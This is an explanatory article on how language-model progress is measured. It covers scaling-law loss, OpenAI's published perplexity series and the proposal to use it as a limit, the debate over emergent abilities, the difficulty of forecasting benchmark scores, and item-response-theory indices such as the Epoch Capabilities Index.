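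Loss is also somewhat related to what models can do. Across 74 multiple-choice tasks, a model's perplexity strongly predicts how well it learns from examples in its prompt, regardless of the model's size. Predicting accuracy on a particular task from loss is harder.

### Poor returns or steady progress

A power law can look discouraging. In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) argued that the computing costs of progress were rapidly becoming unsustainable.

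Thompson and colleagues start their theoretical argument from the compute needed for training, which is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of data points. Deep learning works best when a model has more parameters than data points, so the two must grow together, and compute then grows at least as the square of the number of data points. In statistical theory, the root mean squared error (RMSE), a measure of typical prediction error, falls at best in proportion to one over the square root of the number of data points. Halving the error therefore takes at least four times the data and sixteen times the compute. The researchers write this as compute growing with the fourth power of performance, which treats performance as 1/RMSE.

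Real systems did worse than this best case. On ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising objects in photographs, compute grew with about the ninth power of performance, here defined as the inverse of the error rate. Halving the error rate therefore took about 500 times the compute, with a confidence interval from 128 to about 15,000 times. For object detection and machine translation, the power was around 50, which makes halving the error rate infeasible.

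The shape of the performance trajectory depends on how performance is defined. In a simulation elsewhere in the same paper, Thompson and colleagues measure performance as the negative logarithm of the mean squared error. On that definition, their fourth-power law becomes an exponential one, in which each additional point of performance requires a hundred times as much compute as the last. Returns per unit of compute diminish on both definitions, but by the paper's own figures, the compute used in leading systems grew about tenfold a year from 2012 to 2019. At that pace and in the theoretical best case, performance defined as 1/RMSE would grow exponentially, by 78 percent a year, while performance defined as the logarithm would grow linearly, by half a point a year.

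The warning about cost still holds, because halving the error costs the same whatever it is called. Whether it is worth the money depends on how useful a smaller error is, and the power law contains no information about that.

The philosopher Toby Ord made a similar point about language models in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). He observed that AI systems had improved remarkably quickly, yet the scaling laws that inspired the spending show extremely poor returns. With Kaplan's exponent of 0.05, halving the loss takes 2²⁰ (about a million) times as much compute.

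The million-fold figure depends on measuring loss from zero. In the corrected Chinchilla formula, no amount of compute could halve the loss of a model like Chinchilla, because half of its 1.97 loss is far below the formula's floor. Halving only the loss above the floor takes about 49 times the compute. That is still expensive for one halving, so part of the paradox remains.

A small change in average loss can accompany a large change in what a model can do. Most tokens in a text are easy, and much of a model's average loss comes from spelling, grammar and stock phrases. Suppose that one token in a thousand is the answer to a mathematics problem, and that a new model gives these answers a probability of 90 percent where the old one gave 1 percent. The new model would be far more useful for mathematics, but the average loss would fall by only 0.0045, or about a quarter of a percent of Chinchilla's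 loss.

This doesn't show that small reductions in loss are large gains in ability, because slightly better guesses about commas could produce the same 0.0045 reduction. The average loss would be the same in both cases, so optimists and pessimists both need evidence from outside the loss curve.

### OpenAI's perplexity series

For years, the leading companies treated the losses of their best models as trade secrets. On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The figures are log-perplexities, another name for cross-entropy loss, for base models, which have been pretrained but not post-trained. The test text is a held-out portion of OpenAI's own code, meaning that developers keep it out of the training data. Hindustan Times, in *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*,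 describes it as a fixed snapshot.

| Base model | Log-perplexity | Probability of the right token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | about 0.76 | 47% | new results on open mathematics problems |
| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% | further abilities, as yet unknown |

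The third column converts the loss *L* to e^−*L*, assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms. The result is a geometric mean of token probabilities, so the model gives many tokens a far higher probability and some a far lower one.

The decline was uneven. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3 and fell much further with GPT-6.2 and the next internal model. OpenAI attributes the steep improvement in 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to help from AI systems.

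We can't tell how much of the remaining distance this covered, because Pachocki says OpenAI does not know the floor for this text. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have removed about half of GPT-4's loss above the floor if the floor were 0.60, but only a quarter if it were 0.30. Pachocki expects progress on perplexity to appear slower near the floor, while smaller gains come with "larger leaps in model intelligence". That may well be right, but checking it requires some other measure of intelligence.

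### Which text, and whose tokens

What a loss means depends on the text it is measured on. GPT-3.5's loss of 0.99 on OpenAI's code is far below 1.82, the floor in the Chinchilla formula for DeepMind's text. Code is more repetitive than most of that text, so the next token is easier to predict.

A large test text usually mixes several kinds of writing. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Language Model Fit*, object to the common practice of reporting one perplexity for such a mixture, and their benchmark, Paloma, measures fit to each domain separately. If a test text contains equal amounts of code and prose, a model whose loss falls by 0.2 on code and rises by 0.1 on prose has a lower average loss, even though it has become worse for people who work with prose.

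OpenAI's series covers only code, which Pachocki reports because OpenAI relies on it most. Using a single domain avoids mixing domains, but a company that puts more code into its training data should expect a lower loss on code, whether or not its models have improved at anything else. Pachocki leaves out GPT-2 and GPT-3 because, given what OpenAI trained them on, their predictions of code are a poor guide to their general abilities. The same doubt applies, more weakly, to comparisons between later models.

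OpenAI also changed the tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz passes on the concern that the graph may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer put 5 percent more text into each token, a model that predicted exactly as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of about 0.96 instead of 0.91. That difference would be more than half as large as the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and it could make the graph look flat despite real progress. According to Mowshowitz, Ord also worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, partly because the held-out sample is small.

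Outsiders can solve some of these problems if companies cooperate. Microsoft, with OpenAI's permission, tested its model MAI-2 Base on the same code and got a loss of 0.819, close to that of the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The two losses are comparable because the companies use the same tokenizer. For comparisons with companies that use other tokenizers, Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, suggested bits per byte and noted that these comparisons would also need different test data. Bits per byte would correct for differences in tokenizers, but not for differences in training data.

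### What a base model's loss leaves out

The flat stretch in OpenAI's graph is hard to reconcile with what users saw. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 the company introduced reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer and are much better at mathematics and programming. In Mowshowitz's reading, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. Epoch AI likewise believes that for GPT-5 OpenAI scaled up post-training on a smaller model, partly because competition left it little time. (In late 2024, as Transformer recalls in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, headlines had already declared the scaling of pretraining dead.)

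Base-model loss does not reflect these gains because the model must predict each token of an existing text immediately, without first writing out its reasoning. Pachocki acknowledges that such reasoning does not lower perplexity, even though it greatly increases what a model can do. Someone who saw only the loss curve would have missed most of what happened at OpenAI in those years.

A lower pretraining loss can be a disadvantage later. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer et al., 2025) compared two versions of a small open model, one pretrained on 2.3 trillion tokens and the other on 3 trillion. After the same kind of instruction training, the version with more pretraining did over 2 percent worse on several standard benchmarks, because the extra pretraining had made it more sensitive to later changes in its parameters. The result concerns small models trained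 on unusually large amounts of data, so it doesn't establish a general rule.

Loss and accuracy can also rank models' predictions differently. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that a more confident model gets a better perplexity only if its accuracy rises enough to match. Suppose one model makes yes-or-no predictions that are right 70 percent of the time and always gives its answer a probability of 0.70, for a loss of 0.61. A second is right 80 percent of the time but always gives its answer a probability of 0.99, for a loss of 0.93. The first model has the better perplexity, although the second is right more often. The first would suit uses that need well-calibrated probabilities, such as weather forecasting, while the second would suit uses where only the answers matter.

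Users don't pay for next-token prediction, and people are not very good at it. *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction* describes an experiment in which people did consistently worse than a 125-million-parameter model, about the size and quality of the first GPT. That model was not good enough to use for writing reports. Measured by loss, AI passed humans before it could do most of the tasks that people now pay for.

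In the forum discussion *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*, one participant thought GPT-3 was only a year or two ahead of the existing trend and found the excitement hard to explain. Another replied that GPT-3's impact had nothing to do with its perplexity on Penn Treebank, an old collection of test text. Pachocki would probably say that the new ability, learning a task from a few examples in the prompt, came from better prediction. Both views can be right, since better prediction may have produced the ability even if no one could have foreseen it from the loss curve.

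### Loss as a speed limit

Pachocki published the series to support his proposal that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they reach a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI systems. One such milestone would be a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. He also forecasts that AI could produce a rush of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

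Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the essay the most important thing the company had published in a while. Ajeya Cotra of METR welcomed it and called perplexity a natural quantity to limit. Her pseudonymous colleague Tenobrus, speaking personally, was unsure that perplexity was exactly the right quantity but thought it much better than compute. Much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently, and a cap on compute would not limit those efficiency gains.

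Google DeepMind researchers say that a low perplexity score does not prove accuracy, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. The article also notes that Pachocki did not name a first limit or a date. *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (International Business Times, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal does not specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it.

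A limit on loss would also have the weaknesses of loss as a measure. A developer could stay above a limit on base-model loss and still make its systems far more capable through post-training, much as OpenAI did between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. If the limit applied to loss on code, the developer could stay above it by training on less code. The "other measurements" in Pachocki's proposal would have to detect both.

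Mowshowitz has a more basic doubt about the link between loss and the abilities Pachocki describes. Loss fell as mathematical ability rose, but nearly everything about these models was improving over the same period, so the correlation is weak evidence that one caused the other. The critic Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the graph. Pachocki expects new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be, and he adds that OpenAI may not be testing for them today.

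## Benchmark accuracy and the dispute over emergent abilities

A loss curve does not show what a model can do, so developers test models on benchmarks. As models grow, scores on some benchmarks stay at the level of guessing and then rise steeply. Since 2022, researchers have argued over whether these jumps reflect abrupt changes in the models or result from how the benchmarks are scored.

### From an answer to a score

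To produce a benchmark score, a program puts each question into a prompt, runs the model, applies a scoring rule to the output and averages the scores. The prompt may contain only the question or begin with a few solved examples, which researchers call few-shot prompting. It may also ask the model to write out its reasoning. Any of these choices can change a model's score.

Suppose the question is 48 × 37, and the right answer is 1776. One model writes 1766 and another writes 9. Exact match awards a point only if the output is identical to the target, so both models get zero. Edit distance is the smallest number of symbols to insert, delete or replace to turn the output into the target, which is 1 for the first model and 4 for the second. A third measure is the probability that the model gave to 1776, regardless of what it wrote. That probability can rise from one in a million to one in ten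 while some other number remains the most likely answer.

Multiple-choice accuracy usually depends on probabilities too. The program awards a point if the model gives the correct option a higher probability than any other listed option. With four options, random guessing earns 25 percent on average. The Brier score uses the same probabilities but gives partial credit. It adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the ideal ones, which are 1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest. A perfect model scores 0, and a model that always gives each of four options 25 percent scores 0.75.

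### The abilities on the original list

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, reported a "significant jump" in arithmetic performance between the second-largest version, with 13 billion parameters, and the largest, with 175 billion. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of such cases. They called an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models", and argued that such abilities so defined could not be predicted by extrapolating from smaller models.

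The table lists some of their cases, with the training compute at which scores first rose clearly above chance. The unit of compute is the floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic.

| Ability | Model family | Training compute | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 8-digit numbers with written working | LaMDA | 9 × 10¹⁹ | 40 million |
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 2 × 10²² | 13 billion |
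| Word problems with written reasoning | LaMDA | 1 × 10²³ | 68 billion |
| MMLU, examination questions in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ | 175 billion |
| TruthfulQA, questions that invite false answers | Gopher | 5 × 10²³ | 280 billion |
| Word in Context, judging the sense of a word | PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 540 billion |

The thresholds differ by a factor of nearly 30,000, so models did not become generally capable at any single size. The threshold for a given ability can also vary. Wei and colleagues expected better training data to lower it, and LaMDA, a Google model, needed about five times as much compute as GPT-3 for the same arithmetic benchmark.

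Benchmark scores that stay flat as models grow can mislead experts, as happened with the Word in Context benchmark. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it when given a single example. OpenAI suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same one-directional design and about eight times the compute.

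It is harder to say how sudden the jumps were, because each family contained only a few models. On MMLU, models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing, and models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better. Compute increased thirtyfold between those two groups, so a score that climbed gradually across that gap would look like a step on the chart.

Wei and colleagues also considered whether the scoring rule hid steady improvement. On six of the tasks, they measured the cross-entropy loss of the correct answers and found that it improved even among small models whose scores were close to random. They still thought the scoring rule was an incomplete explanation at best, since jumps also appeared on classification tasks, which have no intermediate steps to get partly right.

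### Blaming the metric

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) explain emergent abilities mainly by the scoring rule. They assume that loss per token falls smoothly as models grow, so the probability of getting a token right rises smoothly. The chance of an exact match is that probability raised to the power of the number of tokens in the answer, as in the earlier example of three systems working through long tasks. If the probability per token goes from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, exact match on a five-token answer goes from 3 to 17 to 59 percent, while the expected number of wrong tokens falls linearly from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5.

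Small test sets make the effect worse. A model that answers 3 in 1,000 addition problems correctly will score zero on a 100-question test about three times out of four, and a reader of the chart will conclude that it cannot add at all.

To test the explanation, Schaeffer and colleagues ran four GPT-3 models, with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters, on two tasks: multiplying two 2-digit numbers and adding two 4-digit numbers. Under exact match, accuracy on the longer answers showed the familiar jump. The same outputs improved smoothly when scored by edit distance. When the researchers generated many more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance under exact match, and accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly as the formula predicts. This is good evidence that the small models' accuracy was not zero. It is weaker evidence that performance improves smoothly,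 because the largest model had 26 times as many parameters as the next one, and almost any rising line through four points looks smooth.

They then turned to BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks from many contributors and the source of many of Wei and colleagues' examples. In a hand-labelled list of emergent abilities, only four of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed any, and two of those, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy, accounted for over 92 percent of the cases. If the abilities themselves had appeared suddenly, the jumps should have shown up under most reasonable metrics. The 92 percent figure would be stronger evidence if it were compared with the share of tasks those two metrics score, since metrics used on most tasks would account for most of the jumps under any theory. The test on LaMDA avoids this problem by keeping the task and the model fixed and changing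 the metric from multiple-choice accuracy to the Brier score, which made the jumps disappear.

Chance may have produced some of the claimed cases as well. With at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, researchers had a great many curves in which to find a jump. (The paper puts the number at about a million, though the three figures multiply to 88,000.)

In their last experiment, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately created jumps in the measured performance of image models, where nobody had reported any. The average error of small networks that compress and reconstruct photographs falls smoothly as the networks grow. When the researchers instead counted the share of photographs with an error below a chosen cutoff, a reconstruction ability seemed to emerge. They also tested networks that classify handwritten characters, and got the same effect by awarding a point only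 when a network classified a whole group correctly.

Schaeffer and his co-authors write that some claimed abilities appear to be mirages, and that nothing in their paper should be read as claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities. Schaeffer went further when he told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The experiments support the more cautious claim, since they show that a metric can make smooth improvement look like a jump, but not that every jump arose this way. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the work fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

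### Which metric the user cares about

All-or-nothing metrics are the natural choice for tasks in which a partly correct answer is useless, such as a bookkeeper's sum, a computer program that has to run, or a proof that can't have gaps. Edit distance treats 1775 and 2776 as equally close to 1776, although one is off by 1 and the other by 1,000, and for most purposes both are wrong. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) makes a similar objection, arguing that the dispute also depends on what a metric means for actual mastery of the task. Schaeffer and colleagues partly concede the point, writing that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences and that they know of no study of whether human judgment has thresholds of this kind.

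In innovation theory, the probability of a correct token is close to a technical characteristic, and a correct sum is a service. A smooth change in a technical characteristic can bring a sudden change in a service. For example, an airliner's range can grow by a steady few percent a year until, one year, it can cross an ocean without stopping. An airline that sees a new service and an engineer who sees nothing unusual in the aircraft are both right.

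The two sides can still disagree about whether jumps in benchmark scores are predictable. If the mirage argument is right, researchers should be able to forecast a jump by measuring the smooth quantity, extrapolating it, and converting the result into the score that users care about. Whether this works is an empirical matter, and some jumps remain when researchers change the metric.

### Thresholds in the loss

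In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues plotted benchmark scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on twelve benchmarks at many points during training. Models with the same loss scored about the same, regardless of their size or how much text they had processed.

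On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved steadily from the start as loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a Chinese examination set called C-Eval, and two sets of school mathematics problems, one in English and one in Chinese. Scores on these four stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed. Du and colleagues think the four improved later because they are harder, requiring wider knowledge or several steps of reasoning.

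They plotted the probability of the correct option and the Brier score for MMLU and C-Eval to check whether the scoring rule was responsible. Both measures showed a turning point at about the same loss. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but only towards 0.75, which a model can reach by giving all four options equal probability on every question. A smoothly improving Brier score therefore does not prove that an ability is growing. This weakens the LaMDA comparison, unless LaMDA's Brier scores were already below 0.75, or the equivalent for its tasks.

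Du and colleagues conclude that continuous metrics cannot remove the turning point, but their evidence is narrower than that. They tried continuous metrics on the two multiple-choice examinations but not on the mathematics problems, and they did not plot the log probability of the correct answer, which Wei and colleagues had found to improve early on other tasks. The curve also bends and then climbs gradually, which is less dramatic than a jump. But a bend is enough to make extrapolation fail. A forecaster who had only models with a loss above 2.2 would have drawn flat lines through both the models' accuracy on MMLU and the probability they gave to the correct option.

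The 2.2 threshold applies only to their text and tokenizer, as they acknowledge. They could find it only by training models past it, so such a threshold is more useful for explaining a jump than for predicting the next one.

### Ten models that differ only by chance

A number called the seed determines the random parameter values from which training begins. Most of the models in this dispute were trained once, with one seed. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports results from many models that differ only in their seed. On one addition task, which used longer numbers than the models saw in training, some models of the same size could add these numbers and others generalised poorly, with few in between.

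If 20 percent of the runs at one model size learn the task, 50 percent at the next and 80 percent at the one after, the average over many runs rises in even steps. A developer that trains only one model at each size might see failure, failure and success, and report an emergent ability. With other seeds, it could get three successes. The paper shows that researchers can easily pick seeds that give either a smooth curve or a sudden jump.

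*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) looks for the cause inside the networks. It uses Pythia, a family of small open models, in five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. The overall loss falls smoothly during training, but certain abilities appear abruptly when a model learns the attention patterns a task depends on, and the timing varies with the seed. An attention pattern determines which earlier tokens the network uses to predict the next one. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) likewise reports sudden changes in several continuous measures at once, including word length and vocabulary.

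These results make it hard to maintain that all emergence is an artefact of scoring. In the Pythia models, something identifiable changes inside the network. The results also change the forecasting problem, because the probability that a run acquires an ability may be what grows predictably with size. But all of these models are tiny by current standards. A large developer seldom trains its biggest model ten times, so nobody outside the companies knows how much luck matters at that scale.

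### How wrong answers spoil the forecast

Accuracy is hard to forecast even without thresholds or unlucky seeds. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced the difficulty through the steps used to calculate a multiple-choice score. ("Downstream" tasks are those other than the next-token prediction the model was trained for.) The steps are as follows.

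1. The program takes the log probability that the model gives to the correct option, out of everything it could have written.
2. It converts this into an ordinary probability.
3. It divides by the total probability of the listed options, which gives the correct option's share.
4. It awards a point if that share is the largest.

Here is an invented question with four options, put to a small model and a large one.

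| Model | Correct option | Wrong options | Correct option's share | Point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.010 | 0.004, 0.004, 0.002 | 50% | yes |
| Large | 0.100 | 0.150, 0.030, 0.020 | 33% | no |

The large model assigns the correct answer ten times the probability but is still marked wrong. Training has shifted probability toward the listed options, and one wrong option has gained more than the right one.

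To see how often this matters, Schaeffer and colleagues tested five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and measured how closely the models' results on each question followed training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log probability of the correct option had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90 percent of the questions. Step 2 does not change the ranking of models. After step 3, only about 40 percent of the questions still had a correlation above 0.75, and step 4 reduced the share further. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

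The fluctuations do not cancel out over thousands of questions, because the point for each question depends on whether one particular wrong option overtakes the right one. If probability moves from one wrong option to another, the score may change a lot or not at all. The Brier score does not help much, since it also depends on the wrong options. The 2023 paper used that score to show smooth improvement, which is compatible with this finding because a curve can be smooth in hindsight and still be hard to extrapolate. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option separately. They found that right and wrong options tend to gain probability together as compute grows, but for a given probability of the right option, the probability of the wrong ones varies by several orders of magnitude.

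### Forecasts in two steps and in one

Developers forecast scores anyway, because a large training run costs too much to start without an estimate of the result. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes Meta's two-step method. Meta first trained small models with up to 10²² operations and fitted a line relating compute to the log probability of the correct answers on a benchmark. It then fitted an S-shaped curve relating that log probability to accuracy. Meta combined the two fits to forecast the accuracy of its largest model, which used 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, 3,800 times the small models' maximum. The forecast for ARC Challenge was only slightly too low.

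For the second step, Meta added its older and larger Llama 2 models, because the small models alone would have covered only the lower part of the S-curve. This is sensible for a benchmark on which existing models already do fairly well. But if no model has an ability yet, there are no data to fit the upper part of the curve, and the dispute about emergence began over abilities of this kind.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined how often pretraining loss could be used to forecast task accuracy. They revisited 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that accuracy followed a simple function of loss on 18 of them, or 39 percent. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, scattered widely, showed no trend or jumped.

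Lourie and colleagues also found that results can depend on details most readers of a chart never see. Measuring loss on a different text can reverse the comparison between two sets of training data. On CoQA, a conversational question-answering test, models trained on the RedPajama corpus seemed to improve sooner than those trained on C4 when the researchers measured loss on web text, but C4 seemed better when they used computer code. CommonsenseQA gave an irregular curve in one research group's set-up and a clean one in another's, though both groups had trained on some of the same text. Among other differences, one group's software offered fewer answer options. That software also included another benchmark with wrong answers marked as correct, so the researchers excluded that benchmark.

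The 39 percent figure comes from one collection of research models, and noise in small models can hide a trend that would appear in larger ones, so it is not a reliable estimate of the share of all abilities that are predictable. In one study, the trend was missing on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, only because the models' losses were too similar. Lourie and colleagues accept that better measurement may solve some of these problems.

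A team at Apple is more optimistic. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skip the intermediate loss, on the grounds that errors in two fitted steps compound. Their formula relates accuracy directly to training compute:

−ln *Q* = *A*/*C*^α.

In the formula, *C* is compute, *A* and α are constants for each benchmark, and *Q* is accuracy, rescaled so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. The researchers trained models with up to 17 billion parameters, fitted the formula to the smaller runs' scores on twelve benchmarks, and used it to predict the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The predictions were off by 2 percentage points on average and by 5.6 points on the school mathematics problems.

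This result is useful for planning the next model in a series. It is less informative about emergence, because Krajewski and colleagues fitted only runs that scored at least 5 points above chance. Excluding the other runs is reasonable, since scores near chance are mostly noise, but it removes the flat stretch before a jump. A factor of 6.7 is also modest compared with Meta's 3,800, and the team kept the ratio of training tokens to parameters fixed for these tests.

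*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reviews these methods and finds that downstream scores are still hard to predict reliably, mainly because tasks respond to scale so differently. It tries to forecast the scores without assuming a fixed formula.

### When the questions run out

Under Krajewski's formula, as in the earlier example of multi-step tasks, one regular process looks first like emergence and later like a slowdown. −ln *Q* halves each time compute grows by a fixed factor. Accuracy that starts at 1 percent rises with successive halvings to 10, 32, 56, 75, 87 and 93 percent.

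Saturation is the slowdown in a benchmark score as it nears its maximum. That maximum is 100 percent in principle but often lower in practice, because many benchmarks contain ambiguous questions or wrong answer keys. A score rises quickly while models are improving on questions of the most common difficulty, and slowly once only a few very hard or faulty questions are left.

MMLU had served as an example of emergence in 2022, but two years later someone who followed only that benchmark would have thought that progress had nearly stopped. In OpenAI's announcement *Hello GPT-4o* (2024), the original GPT-4 scores 86.4 percent on MMLU, and GPT-4o, released fourteen months later, scores 88.7. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the same models score 42.5 and 76.6 percent. The difference shows that a small gain on a test with little room left for improvement is poor evidence of a general slowdown.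 It doesn't show that GPT-4o was much better at everything, and training on similar problems may account for part of the MATH gain.

FrontierMath's hardest tier, Tier 4, went from launch to saturation in fourteen months. According to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026), the best score was about 5 percent when Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent. It then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

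The two scores come from slightly different versions of the test. Epoch found errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems and published a corrected version in June 2026, which has 43 problems instead of 50. Errors can explain only a small part of the rise, though. Even if 42 percent of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a perfect model would have scored 58 percent in 2025, far above the actual score of 5 percent.

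The next model can gain at most 2.4 points on this chart, after scores rose by more than 90 points in little over a year. The curve will flatten whether mathematical ability stalls, keeps improving at the same pace or doubles. To distinguish between these cases, researchers have to use harder problems, on which scores start again near zero.

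## Indices that combine many benchmarks

When researchers replace a saturated benchmark with a harder one, the old and new scores can't be compared directly. A model that scores 5 percent on the new test may be more able than one that scores 95 percent on the old test, but the two scores alone are not enough to tell. Examination boards have the same problem when pupils sit different papers. Their statisticians solve it with item response theory, which several groups now apply to AI.

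### Why one benchmark cannot cover many years

Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. They would last longer if their questions varied more in difficulty, but they would then compare similar models less precisely. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on LessWrong, gives the example of a 1,000-question test. If the questions are all about equally hard, the test separates models near that level very well but hardly separates others. Varying the difficulty widely lets the test cover more models, but leaves few questions at each level, so the results are noisy.

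Models differ in capability by more than any one test can measure. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much more capable. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly full marks on WinoGrande, a 2019 test in which models identify what a pronoun in a sentence refers to. A trend line from GPT-2 to o3 therefore needs several tests and a way to combine them.

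### Joining two tests through a shared model

Item response theory estimates the ability of the test takers and the difficulty of the questions together, from the record of who answered what correctly. Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, treat AI models as the test takers and whole benchmarks as the questions. Their formula is

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*).

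*C* is the model's ability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. The slope α sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 percent. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. The formula can also be written as

ln(score / (1 − score)) = α(*C* − *D*).

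The left side is called the log odds. It is −1 for a score of 27 percent, 0 for 50 percent, 1 for 73 percent, 2 for 88 percent and 3 for 95 percent.

Suppose a model called Old took only an easy test, a model called New took only a hard one, and a model called Middle took both.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | – | 0 |
| Middle | 88% | 27% | 2 |
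| New | – | 73% | 4 |

The last column follows in three steps if both tests have a slope of 1 and we set the difficulty of the easy test to 0.

1. On the easy test, Old's 50 percent means an ability of 0, and Middle's 88 percent means an ability of 2.
2. Middle's 27 percent on the hard test means that the test's difficulty is 1 above Middle's ability, so it is 3.
3. New's 73 percent on the hard test means that New's ability is 1 above that difficulty, so it is 4.

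New is four units ahead of Old, although they have no test in common. The formula also predicts that New would score 98 percent on the easy test and Old would score 5 percent on the hard one.

The result depends on the slopes. If the hard test had a slope of 2, its difficulty would be 2.5 and New's ability would be only 3. Middle's scores alone cannot determine the slope, but adding the scores of another model that took both tests could. If that model scored 95 percent on the easy test, a score of 50 percent on the hard test would imply a slope of 1, and 73 percent would imply a slope of 2. An index therefore needs many models tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks.

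Errors in the shared scores also carry over to other estimates. If Middle had scored 92 percent on the easy test instead of 88, perhaps by luck, the estimates for Middle, the hard test and New would all rise by about 0.45. When a model scores near the top of a test, a few lucky answers or mistakes in the answer key can shift every estimate that depends on that score.

### Building the Epoch Capabilities Index

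The best-known index of this kind is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which applies the method of the Rosetta Stone paper to data that Epoch keeps updating. The paper, by Ho and colleagues, used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. Epoch produced some of the scores itself, with the same set-up for every model, and took the rest from outside sources whose set-ups vary. Ho and colleagues dropped any model with three or fewer scores, and their main analysis used only data from 2023 onwards because earlier data are sparse.

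A program then looks for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that minimise the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. It uses neither release dates nor training compute, so the formula does not assume that ability grows steadily over time.

The benchmark scores don't determine the scale's zero point or unit. Adding the same number to every ability and difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every slope. The researchers therefore set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On this raw scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. For the published index, which combines 41 benchmarks, Epoch AI rescales the abilities so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

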